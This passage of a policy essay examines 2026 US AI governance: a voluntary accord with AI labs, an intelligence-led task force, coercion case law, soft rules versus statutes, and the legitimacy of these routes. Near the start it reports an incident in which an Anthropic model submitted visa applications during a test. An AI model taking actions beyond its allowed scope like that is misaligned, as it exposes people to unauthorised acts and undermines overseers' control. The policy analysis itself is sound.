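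A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), is following up on the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its leaders also include Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the department that had blacklisted Anthropic, who is building the system through which developers will report incidents. The force adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

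In the days before that meeting, the SI Force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force's first case was an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. The leaders cited no known law that required companies to report such incidents to them, and they didn't say what they would do to a company that reported late. At its October meeting, the force discussed no new laws or rules, but it commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers.

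In November officials also offered an incentive by moving to limit the liability of companies that report incidents. A president can tell federal agencies not to punish a company for what it discloses, but generally can't stop injured people from suing under state law. To encourage companies to share data about cyber threats, Congress gave them legal protection by statute in 2015.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the SI Force met the six signatories. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's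 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

The White House published these terms in a post on X. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and still have no completed audit a year later.

| Step in 2026 | Author, and whether the public can read the terms | Legal authority cited | Penalty named |
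|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | White House; public | General presidential powers | None |
| Export letter to Anthropic, 12 June | Commerce Department; not published | Export control law | Fines and prison under that law |
| Review framework, 3 August | Federal agencies, after comments from three developers; not published | Executive Order 14409 | None known |
| Joint Commitment, 29 September | White House and six companies; public | None known | None |
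| Incident-reporting demand, October | SI Force leaders; public | None known | None, only a warning |
| Deadlines, 3 December | SI Force and six companies; public | None known | None |

### What refusal would cost

On paper, the accord is still a voluntary norm. A company that refuses to sign loses nothing under its terms. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither appears to have suffered for it. A signatory that misses the December deadline will break a promise to the president but will not violate federal law.

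A company that refuses risks officials using some unrelated power against it. The companies all have to deal with the same federal government, but some have more to lose than others. SpaceX earns billions of dollars from government launches, and Nvidia needs export licences to sell its best chips in some countries. OpenAI and Anthropic were both exploring stock market listings in June, when a sudden ban on a new model could have frightened investors.

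Even a small chance of retaliation can make a developer comply with a request that costs little. For example, a developer might expect to earn $10 million a day from a new model. An auditor would cost it $5 million, while a government review would delay the model by five days and cost $50 million. If officials took offence at a refusal, they could block the model for 19 days, about as long as Fable 5 was offline, and the developer would lose $190 million. It should hire the auditor if refusing would raise the chance of such a ban by more than about 3 percentage points, but accept the delay only if the increase would be more than about 26 points.

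Vague pressure is therefore better at getting companies to take cheap precautions than expensive ones. Hiring an auditor and convening a board committee are cheap for companies of this size. Nobody promised in the accord to hold back a profitable model for months, which would be expensive.

A company that refused would also find it hard to challenge the pressure itself in court. Courts usually review an agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act only if it is final and has legal consequences, and the Act does not cover the president. The company could sue over a cancelled contract or an export letter, but it would have to show that the stated reason was false or unlawful. A company that gives in before officials act has even less to challenge.

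### The line between persuasion and coercion

Officials may try to persuade a company to change its behaviour and may criticise it harshly, but the First Amendment forbids them to threaten official punishment to suppress speech. The Supreme Court drew this line in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people, thanked them in advance for their "cooperation" and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done about the lists. The commission had no power to ban a book, but one distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The Court held that this was censorship, because people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats.

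*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same rule to a financial regulator. The association alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, told Lloyd's executives she would overlook some of their violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Court unanimously let the case proceed. It considered the official's tone, her power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. In 2025 an appeals court still ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

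Some of these factors fit the events of 2026 well. The SI Force's warning sounded threatening, and its leaders come from agencies that can hurt an AI company. But they named no consequence, and they were asking for accident reports rather than trying to silence an opinion. Requirements to report accidents are common and usually lawful. A company would have a stronger case if officials had retaliated against its speech. Judge Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for speaking out in the Pentagon dispute, but the D.C. Circuit rejected the same argument about the second designation. Since judges disagreed even about a public blacklisting, they are very unlikely to treat a polite request for an auditor as coercion.

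Third parties have an even harder time suing over government pressure. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue because they hadn't shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible and would cause similar harm again. A startup that lost customers because it was not a "trusted partner" could easily face the same problem.

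### Regulation by deal

The law professors Steven Davidoff and David Zaring named this way of governing in a 2009 article, *Regulation by Deal*. *Regulation by Deal* describes how American officials handled the 2008 financial crisis through hurried agreements with individual firms, often at the edge of the officials' legal powers. The results could be hard to predict, as when the government helped rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008 but let Lehman Brothers fail that September.

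In 1997, Lars Noah described a related practice he called administrative arm-twisting, in which an agency threatens a penalty or withholds a benefit to obtain "voluntary" agreement to something it has no power to order. The commitments that preceded the return of Fable 5 come close to this description, though Anthropic has not said that officials demanded them.

In *Agency Threats* (2011), Tim Wu partly defended the practice. He argued that warnings can work better than rules when an industry is changing quickly, because a rule written too early may be wrong and hard to remove. AI is changing about as quickly as any industry could.

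The administration's own case is similar. In the order, Trump refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" but accepted that advanced models raise new security problems. Officials also moved much faster than legislators usually do. Six companies had dates for hiring auditors within ten weeks of signing the accord, while Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028. Voters elected the president and can blame him and his party if the arrangement fails.

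The companies are happier with the accord, in which signatories help decide how demanding their promises are, than with officials acting alone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented the accord as a way to give the public confidence in the technology, and as a start that the whole industry could join (The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026)). After its models came back, Anthropic called for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to all developers of the most capable models.

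Some critics think the arrangement is too weak. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Others think it is too strong, including Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, who called the secret framework a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had done.

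Both complaints are fair, because the written promises require little while the officials behind them have a great deal of discretion. A developer can satisfy every term with a weak audit, and another can do careful work and still lose its model for three weeks, neither of which helps safety much. The government also sent Anthropic a legal order and OpenAI a request within the same month, and such unequal treatment makes it hard for other companies to learn what officials want.

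The president's election only partly answers the democratic objection. Voters can judge the accord because its terms are public, but neither they nor most members of Congress can judge a framework they are not allowed to read.

### What Congress was doing

Legislators had several bills that would have dealt with the same risks openly. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of the most capable models under civilian leadership. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, told Nolan that this work "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". In June she had described the administration's choice of who could use new models as "No law. No process. No oversight."

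Opponents blocked another bill, which would have given the government access to models for 45 days, 50% longer than Trump's voluntary review. The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills are also pending, as is the AI Civil Rights Act, which would require developers to evaluate certain systems before deployment. The Congressional Research Service also lists a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with rules on transparency and security testing.

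None of these bills was close to passing, so the president did not take a decision away from a Congress that was about to make it. Still, a statute would have given developers a public text, a defined penalty and a court to appeal to. The accord may have made the bills less likely to pass, because legislators who don't want to vote on AI can now point to the companies' promises. It could also help the bills' supporters if the companies miss their deadlines. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, three days after the signatories' deadline for hiring auditors.

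## Whether these routes bring useful safety requirements sooner

The December deadline for the accord's six signatories will come long before any federal statute on the same subject. Supporters say speed is the main advantage of voluntary norms, but a rule that binds early does no good if companies ignore it, or if they follow it carefully and cause just as much harm as before. For AI, there is less evidence on whether companies comply than on how soon rules bind, and less still on whether harm falls.

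### Months from first text to first duty

The table shows how long several norms took to go from first published text to first binding duty. The times for the three ordinary statutes at the bottom are counted from the first bill or official proposal.

| Norm or law | First text | First binding duty | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA's AI clause | March 2026 | October 2026, federal sellers | 7 |
| FATF rules on cryptocurrency transfers | June 2019 | January 2020 in Singapore, December 2024 in the EU | 7 and 66 |
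| Developers' own safety policies | September 2023 | January 2026, California's SB 53 | 27 |
| NIST's 110 security requirements | June 2015 | December 2017, defence contractors | 30 |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | February 2014 | May 2017, federal agencies | 39 |
| NIST AI RMF | January 2023 | No general duty yet | 46 so far |
| Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights | February 2012 | None | Never |
| Statute: Texas AI law | December 2024 | January 2026 | 12 |
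| Statute: EU AI Act | April 2021 | February 2025, bans on some uses | 45 |
| Statute: EU data protection regulation (GDPR) | January 2012 | May 2018 | 76 |

The median time for the five voluntary texts that became binding was 27 months, compared with 45 months for the statutes. But this comparison makes the voluntary routes look faster than they were. The Cybersecurity Framework's figure excludes the year NIST spent writing it, whereas the figures for statutes include most of the drafting and all of the political fighting. With that year included, the framework took 51 months, longer than the EU AI Act. GSA's first text was a draft of a binding clause, not a voluntary norm. The California legislature made developers' safety policies enforceable, so that case is evidence for statutes as much as for soft law.

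The sample is also small and hand-picked. People write about guidelines that became binding and forget most of the others. Stalled bills such as the AI Civil Rights Act are missing too. Ten cases chosen this way can't give an average speed for either route, or show that the route caused the difference in speed rather than the subject or the political moment.

Legislatures aren't always slower than these routes. Texas had a law in force about a year after the first bill. In early 2012 the White House published voluntary privacy principles, which never became binding, and the European Commission proposed a privacy statute. The statute took more than six years to become binding, but it now covers nearly every company that handles Europeans' personal data.

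### Compliance with the promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments on AI, which sixteen companies eventually signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) splits them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

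The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, met 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the sixteen had published no evidence of any of the three protections the researchers looked for.

These scores measure published evidence rather than conduct, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. For example, all sixteen had reported what their models could do, but companies also have a marketing reason to do that.

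At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Twelve of the twenty published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) pointed out that none of the three Chinese signatories was among them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that the Chinese developer Z.ai and France's Mistral still hadn't published one by June 2026.

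*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The criteria were deliberately demanding, and low scores are to be expected in such a young field. But a company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting commitments from other frameworks.

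| Company | 2023 White House indicators met | 2025 framework score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two columns measure different things, so a lower number on the right doesn't mean a company got worse. A high framework score also wouldn't prove that a company follows its framework. xAI had promised to share its evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report such results.

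Some promises did affect releases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that they couldn't rule out that new models had crossed their danger thresholds. Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards in such a case, and the company released Claude Opus 4 with them that May.

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Google DeepMind used to define one threshold as AI that substantially accelerates research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the pace of 2020 to 2024. The new version omits the figure and refers only to "historical rates", although the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its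 capability levels.

The 75% leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. Once these are included, weakened commitments make up just under half of changes. Language models did much of the coding, and no other person checked it independently of Zhu. On a strict reading, developers left 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones unidentified in their announcements. They did not become more open after SB 53 began requiring them to justify material changes. They left 60% of changes unidentified in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect.

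### Whether harm falls

No study appears to have measured whether the White House or Seoul promises made AI less harmful. Compliance scores can't substitute for that evidence. For example, the promise to watermark AI-generated content had the highest average score in the study of the White House promises, 92%, partly because companies that make no images or sound received full marks.

*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) tested whether watermarks survived ordinary editing, such as paraphrasing a text or adding noise to a recording. Detectors recognised 19 of 20 edited images and videos but only 1 of 20 edited texts and sound clips. The test was small and used openly available watermarking tools. Even so, a company could keep its promise by adding such a mark to every text it generates, yet leave readers unable to recognise most of those texts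 after a light edit. The EU and California have both passed laws that require marking but don't define how much editing a mark must survive.

Older industries offer better evidence. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American public came to distrust the whole chemical industry. Five years later the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association required no outside checks and expelled no company for falling short.

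In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 and compared each plant's toxicity-weighted emissions with those of similar-sized plants in the same line of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to belong to the industry's self-regulation programme, and King and Lenox found no evidence that members then cleaned up faster than other firms. One explanation they offer is that membership made good and bad firms look alike to outsiders, so a dirty firm could join for the reputation and do little.

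This result is hard to interpret because firms chose whether to join. If firms joined because they were struggling to reduce pollution, they might have improved slowly with or without the programme. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this by using information about each firm's other plants. A company might join because of political pressure on its plant in New Jersey. That pressure has no direct effect on its plant in Louisiana, so the programme is a more likely cause of any change in pollution there.

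They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Over the same period, pollution at all the plants in the study fell by about 4% a year. The method fails if the company uses what it learned at its New Jersey plants to clean up its plants in Louisiana. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, measured pollution relative to plant size and found an increase of 7% to 9%, but only in some of its models. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

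The same economists reached a more favourable result for serious accidents, meaning those that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* and the article that followed found that membership made these accidents less likely. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A voluntary programme probably works better when it teaches companies to avoid losses they would bear themselves. AI developers likewise have a strong interest in protecting their models from theft, and a weaker one in preventing harm to strangers.

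Outside audits may also help. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities and found that those certified by outside auditors to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, cut their emissions more than the rest, even after allowing for their earlier records. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel found that workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to get certified to OHSAS 18001, a similar standard for workplace safety, and that certification then reduced injuries by about a fifth.

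Comparing certified firms with uncertified ones would therefore exaggerate the benefit. Suppose certified warehouses have four injuries a year per 100 workers and uncertified ones have eight. If the certified warehouses had five before certification and the others have always had eight, certification can explain the fall of one injury but not the whole gap of four. In Responsible Care, the same comparison could understate the benefit, because the worse firms joined.

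The AI scores have the same problem. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, averaged 74% on the White House indicators, compared with 41% for other companies. But the members include several of the world's richest technology companies, which could afford large safety teams whether or not they joined.

ISO/IEC 42001 gives some reason for optimism because it relies on outside auditors, which makes it more like ISO 14001 than the early Responsible Care. The chemical association began requiring outside certification for Responsible Care in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. However, the harm that an AI management system is supposed to prevent has no measure as simple as a count of injuries or tonnes of a chemical. Effective programmes also usually have an outside threat behind them, such as government regulation or pressure from campaign groups,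 according to Andrew King's summary for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

### When an early rule is worth the risk of a mistake

An early rule prevents harm sooner if it is right, but the people writing it know less. Suppose criminals steal $10 million a month by tricking AI agents that pay invoices for small firms. A government buyer could require suppliers to pass an existing security test now, while a statute would take 24 months. If the test works, it would prevent $4 million of theft a month, or $96 million before the statute takes effect.

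But there is a 30% chance that the test misses the trick the criminals use. It would then prevent nothing and waste $5 million of suppliers' money a month until someone removed the requirement. The expected saving is 70% of $96 million, or $67.2 million. The expected waste is 30% of $5 million, or $1.5 million, for each month that a bad requirement would stay in place.

| How long a bad requirement lasts | Expected saving | Expected waste | Net result |
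|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $67.2 million | $18 million | +$49.2 million |
| 24 months | $67.2 million | $36 million | +$31.2 million |
| 84 months | $67.2 million | $126 million | −$58.8 million |

At the assumed chance of error, the buyer is right to impose the test early only if a mistake would last less than about 45 months. If a mistake would last two years, acting early is justified unless the chance of error exceeds 44%. If it would last seven years, the chance of error has to be below about 19%.

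Some mistakes in rules have taken much longer to correct than others. GSA replaced the worst parts of its first AI clause within four months, before they took effect. The Labor Department took about seven years to revoke the trivial workplace rules it had adopted in 1971. The FATF took almost fifteen years to correct its original wording on nonprofits.

The calculation is biased toward waiting because it assumes that the legislature will get the statute right. It also counts only money. If the danger were an irreversible catastrophe, the early rule would be worth a much higher risk of error.

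Faster AI progress strengthens the case both for and against acting early. If better models let criminals steal twice as much, the test might save $8 million a month instead of $4 million. But the criminals' methods would also change faster, so the chance that the test is useless might double to 60%. The expected saving rises to $76.8 million, but the expected waste doubles to $3 million a month, so the early rule loses money on average if a mistake lasts more than about 26 months. Acting early can still be right at this pace, but officials have much less time to notice and remove a bad rule.

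### Do soft rules prepare statutes or replace them?

In this example, the statute arrives after 24 months whatever the buyer does. A real voluntary norm could help a statute pass sooner by giving legislators something to work from, or it could remove the pressure to pass one.

The best evidence that soft rules prepare statutes comes from California. Developers had been publishing safety policies for two years when the legislature passed SB 53. Legislators could therefore see which topics the policies covered, and the companies could hardly call the work impossible. New York and Illinois then copied much of the law. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework spread similarly. Ohio made it part of a legal defence, and Liu names Iowa and Utah among the states that followed. Liu also argues that soft law gives regulators time to build technical skill before they have to enforce a statute.

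One argument against this view is that industries adopt voluntary programmes to avoid regulation. The chemical industry's trade association was founded in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite the researcher Michael Givel, who used the association's once-confidential documents to argue that its Responsible Care programme was a publicity effort to stave off new rules. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) observe that voluntary pollution programmes also give policymakers an easy tool that "does not require an act of Congress".

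Federal AI policy fits this pattern. In 2023 the companies said they intended to keep their White House commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Congress has passed no such law for the most capable models. Instead, six companies signed the Joint Commitment, including five that had signed the 2023 commitments.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most capable models, including the EU, Brazil and Kenya. Only 22% of the provisions it identified on general-purpose AI were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required a developer to evaluate its model. But a count made on one date can't show whether the other 78% are precursors to binding law or substitutes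 for it.

The evidence that soft rules replace statutes is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows what Congress would have done without the companies' promises, and Congress has also failed to pass AI bills on subjects those promises barely touch. There is stronger evidence that soft rules influenced legislation in California, where legislators built directly on the voluntary texts. Those texts probably helped them legislate sooner, but also made it easy to leave the hardest decisions, such as how much danger is acceptable, to the companies.

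The EU worked in the opposite order for general-purpose models. Its legislators wrote the duties into law before the voluntary code existed, so the code could not replace a statute.

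## How to test a route for accountability and repair it

Even when a safety requirement is introduced early and works, the people who must obey it can ask what gave its makers the right to impose it. Political theorists and judges answer this question differently and can reach opposite verdicts on the same rule.

### What makes a rule legitimate?

*Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) builds on Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Scharpf calls the first input legitimacy, which comes from decisions that express what citizens want, and the second output legitimacy, which comes from solving problems that citizens can't solve alone. A security test that a purchasing officer wrote in a week might stop a lot of theft and so do well on output, but it would do badly on input. For Scharpf, though, output legitimacy requires not only useful results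 but also protections, such as individual rights and independent courts, against officials who use their power for themselves or their clients.

Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, adds "throughput", the quality of the process between input (participation) and output (results). Schmidt argues that good results can partly make up for weak participation, and strong participation for poor results. Even an excellent process can't make up for either, and a bad one can damage both. Most repairs improve the process, so this limits what they can achieve. An appeal panel would make the FATF fairer to Kenya, but it would give Kenyan voters no more say over what its standards require.

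In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) argue that international bodies should meet the kind of standards that national courts demand of government agencies: openness, participation, reasoned decisions, legality and review. They apply these standards to the FATF and to some private bodies whose rules matter to the public. Such standards could keep officials within their instructions, protect people's rights and promote democracy. The first two aims don't require a world parliament. On the third, Kingsbury and colleagues concede that "convincing democratic theories for the global sphere are still lacking".

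A stricter view is that only a legislature may settle a contested choice of values. Justice Neil Gorsuch defends a constitutional version of this view in his dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (Gorsuch, 2019). Congress had let the attorney general decide whether a new sex-offender register should cover half a million people convicted before the law passed, and the Supreme Court allowed this. Gorsuch argues that requiring two elected houses to debate a law in public protects minorities and shows voters whom to blame. Legislators who pass a hard question to someone else can take credit for acting and then complain about the result. Gorsuch would still let officials fill in details or determine the facts on which a rule depends.

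Suppose a legislature banned the release of any AI model that could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. An agency could then choose the laboratory test and decide whether a model failed it. If the statute only required developers to "manage serious risks", the agency or the developers would decide how much danger the public has to accept.

This line is hard to draw in practice. Mueller and Yoo, who favour private standards, accept that setting a benchmark for bias means judging how much discrimination is tolerable. Setting almost any technical threshold involves a similar judgment.

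Defenders of the faster routes have three good replies. The first is that elected officials already control government purchasing, since the president directs it and Congress funds it. Voters can punish a president for a bad contract clause, although very few will ever hear about it.

Another argument is that statutes authorise several of these routes. This is a strong point when legislators knew what they were approving, but a statute can leave almost all the content of the rules to be decided later. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which died in 2025, defined "high-impact" systems and the duties attached to them only in general terms, so members voting for it would have authorised rules they had not seen. According to Just Security, critics objected that a ministry would write the actual rules later without further debate in parliament.

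In the United States, Congress's silence about a rule is weak evidence of consent, because 34 of the 100 senators are enough to uphold a president's veto of a repeal. This weakens the third reply, that silence suggests consent because a legislature can override any rule it dislikes.

The strict view is right that legislators should decide how much danger the public should bear. It is less convincing about how to measure that danger. Experts and officials can do most of the measuring if someone independent can correct them.

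### Scoring the routes

In the table, "strong" means a route offers roughly what ordinary American rulemaking offers on that criterion. "Partial" means it offers some of this, and "weak" means it offers little or none. The scores describe a typical rule of each kind.

| Route | Authorisation | Participation | Publicity | Reasons | Review | Ease of repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government contract terms | Partial: legislators fund purchases but rarely vote on terms | Partial: agencies often take comments but can shorten or skip this | Strong: standard clauses are public | Partial: officials need not answer comments | Partial: tribunals interpret terms but don't judge their wisdom | Strong: a president can have a clause withdrawn quickly |
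| Dated standards cited in law | Strong: a legislature or its agency adopts the text | Partial: the public can comment on the citation but seldom reopen the drafting | Partial: the citation is free, but the standard may not be | Partial: the agency explains its choice, but the committee may not | Strong: courts can strike down the rule | Partial: repeal takes a new rule or statute |
| Courts that treat standards as evidence of care | Partial: judges made most of this law, and legislators can change it | Weak: mainly the parties are heard | Partial: judgments are public, but most settlements aren't | Partial: judges explain themselves, but juries don't | Strong: the loser can appeal | Partial: a statute can overrule the courts, slowly |
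| Laws that enforce companies' own policies | Partial: legislators chose the topics, not the safety levels | Weak: the public can't comment on a company's draft | Strong: the company must publish its policy | Partial: the company must justify major changes | Partial: courts can punish a breach but not a low standard | Partial: legislators can repeal the duty but don't control the policy |
| Insurers' conditions | Weak: private firms choose them | Weak: customers can bargain, but accident victims can't | Partial: insurers file some wording with regulators | Weak: an underwriter rarely has to justify a safety condition | Weak: courts enforce policies but seldom question the controls | Partial: legislators can intervene, but insurers can leave |
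| FATF listing | Partial: ministers approve the mandate, not parliaments | Partial: all regions have a voice, but most countries have no vote | Partial: reports are public, but debates are closed | Partial: reports explain grades, but not members' arguments | Weak: no court can overturn a listing | Weak: no single parliament can change the standards |
| White House pressure | Partial: voters chose the president, but no statute sets the terms | Weak: officials choose whom to consult | Partial: some terms are public and some are secret | Weak: officials can make a request without explaining it | Weak: a company can rarely challenge a request in court | Strong: a president can drop the demand at once |

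Adding up the scores would be misleading. Insurers have the most weak entries, but a firm that dislikes one insurer's conditions can often try another or go without cover. A country on the FATF's list can't switch to another body, even though the FATF has fewer weak entries. The scores can also change with how a law is drafted. A law that cites a standard "as revised" would score worse on authorisation and participation than one that cites a dated version.

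### Who gets a hearing

Due process mostly protects the firm named in a decision. If an agency cancels a large supplier's contract, the supplier gets written notice and hires a lawyer to contest the cancellation. It probably also commented on the contract terms, and its engineers may sit on the committee that wrote the standard behind those terms.

A four-person firm has the same formal rights, but responding to a long draft might take a lawyer and an engineer a week each. If the firm employs both, it loses half its staff for that week. Otherwise, it has to pay outsiders. It will usually learn about the rule when a customer asks for the certificate.

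People who use an AI system or are affected by it often have no part in setting its standards. Just Security points out that someone harmed by an automated decision has no way of knowing that the company wrote the standard for judging that decision. *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* (Stewart, 2014) deals with the same problem in international bodies, which can neglect people who have no power over them. *Legitimacy of power exercised by FATF under international law* (Otudor and Bagheri, 2023) gives the Financial Action Task Force as an example, arguing that its standards affect vulnerable people whom nobody considered during the debates.

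Giving firms a right of appeal can make this imbalance worse. Suppose an agency approves AI tools that check photographs for skin cancer. If it wrongly rejects a tool, the manufacturer appeals and the agency has to defend its decision. But patients who get a false all-clear from a wrongly approved tool may not find out for years. An official who wants to avoid appeals will therefore approve doubtful tools. To counter this, patient groups need a right to challenge approvals, and access to the test results to support their challenges.

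### Signs that a rule has escaped oversight

Anyone who has to judge an unfamiliar rule can start with five warning signs.

- Nobody has published the text. Officials may have good reason to keep test questions secret, but that doesn't justify hiding who must take the test or what happens if they fail.
- The text names no legal authority. An official who makes a polite request doesn't need a statute, but one who expects obedience does.
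- There is no appeal. A real appeal has a deadline and goes to someone who can reverse the decision, so an email address for questions doesn't count.
- The authors profit from the rule. For example, Trout and colleagues advise governments to recognise effective private standards in guidance or purchasing. Four of them, including the lead author, work for AIUC, which sells such a standard. They disclose this, and the advice may be sound, but officials should get a second opinion from someone with nothing to sell.
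- The rule has no expiry date. A rule that someone wrote in an emergency can then last for decades because nobody has to defend it again.

A single sign can be harmless. Most statutes, for example, have no expiry date, but the public can read them and courts can review them. A secret rule with no appeal is much more worrying, because the people it harms can't find its mistakes or get anyone to correct them.

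A rule can also pass all five checks and still require very little. Just Security suggests asking whether a regulator could use the rule to judge a company against anything other than the company's own choices.

### Repairs and their costs

Most repairs come from ordinary administrative law. Esty (2006) lists ones that international bodies can use, including published drafts, conflict-of-interest rules, lobbying disclosure and a clearly identified decision-maker.

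The most useful repair for a rule made quickly is an expiry date, so that the rule binds at once but lapses unless officials formally adopt it by a deadline. American workplace law has a similar arrangement. In an emergency, the Labor Department can impose a safety standard immediately, but it then has six months to replace it with a permanent one. It used this power in June 2021 to make hospitals protect their staff from Covid-19. By late December it had not finished the permanent rule, so it withdrew most of the requirements just as the Omicron variant was spreading. An expiry date forces officials to reconsider a bad rule, but it can also end protections while people still need them.

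Free publication is cheap by comparison. If a standards body sells 2,000 copies of a standard a year at $150 each, a government could replace the lost revenue for $300,000 a year. The body would then depend on that government for some of its money, which could make it less willing to disagree with officials.

Governments can also pay public-interest groups to take part. California's utilities regulator compensates groups that make a substantial contribution to its decisions, and customers cover the cost through their utility bills. This rewards useful work over attendance. But groups are paid only after they do the work, and a small charity may not be able to afford the wait. The regulator also decides whose contribution was substantial, so groups may hesitate to antagonize it.

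Conflict-of-interest rules deprive committees of expertise, as the European Commission argued about its AI standards. A committee could limit the loss by letting AI developers' staff give evidence and answer questions but not take part in the final vote. It would still hear a one-sided account of what is practical unless it also had independent experts.

The main drawback of giving written reasons is delay. Kingsbury and colleagues report that the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors whose standards are not legally binding, has posted drafts of its rules online, invited comments and explained its revisions. They found that few global bodies gave reasons for their rules. An agency that receives 75 comments can group them by subject and answer the main objections within weeks. The delay grows if courts punish every gap in the answers, because officials then write their answers to satisfy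 a judge.

Legislative ratification is the most demanding repair. British ministers can bring some regulations into force at once, but these lapse unless Parliament approves them within a fixed period, often 28 or 40 days. England's first Covid-19 lockdown began this way on 26 March 2020. The House of Commons approved the regulations on 4 May, after ministers had amended them. Members could only accept or reject the text, and few would have voted to end the lockdown immediately.

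In the United States, Justice Brett Kavanaugh has suggested that courts might require some independent agencies to submit their rules to Congress for approval, according to a *Harvard Law Review* comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Requiring such approval for AI rules would satisfy the strict view of legitimacy better than any other repair, but it would also let Congress block a useful rule by doing nothing. A guaranteed vote by a fixed date would reduce that risk. Congress already has a fast procedure for repealing recent agency rules, which prevents a minority of senators from blocking the vote.

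### The UN Ombudsperson as a model for appeals

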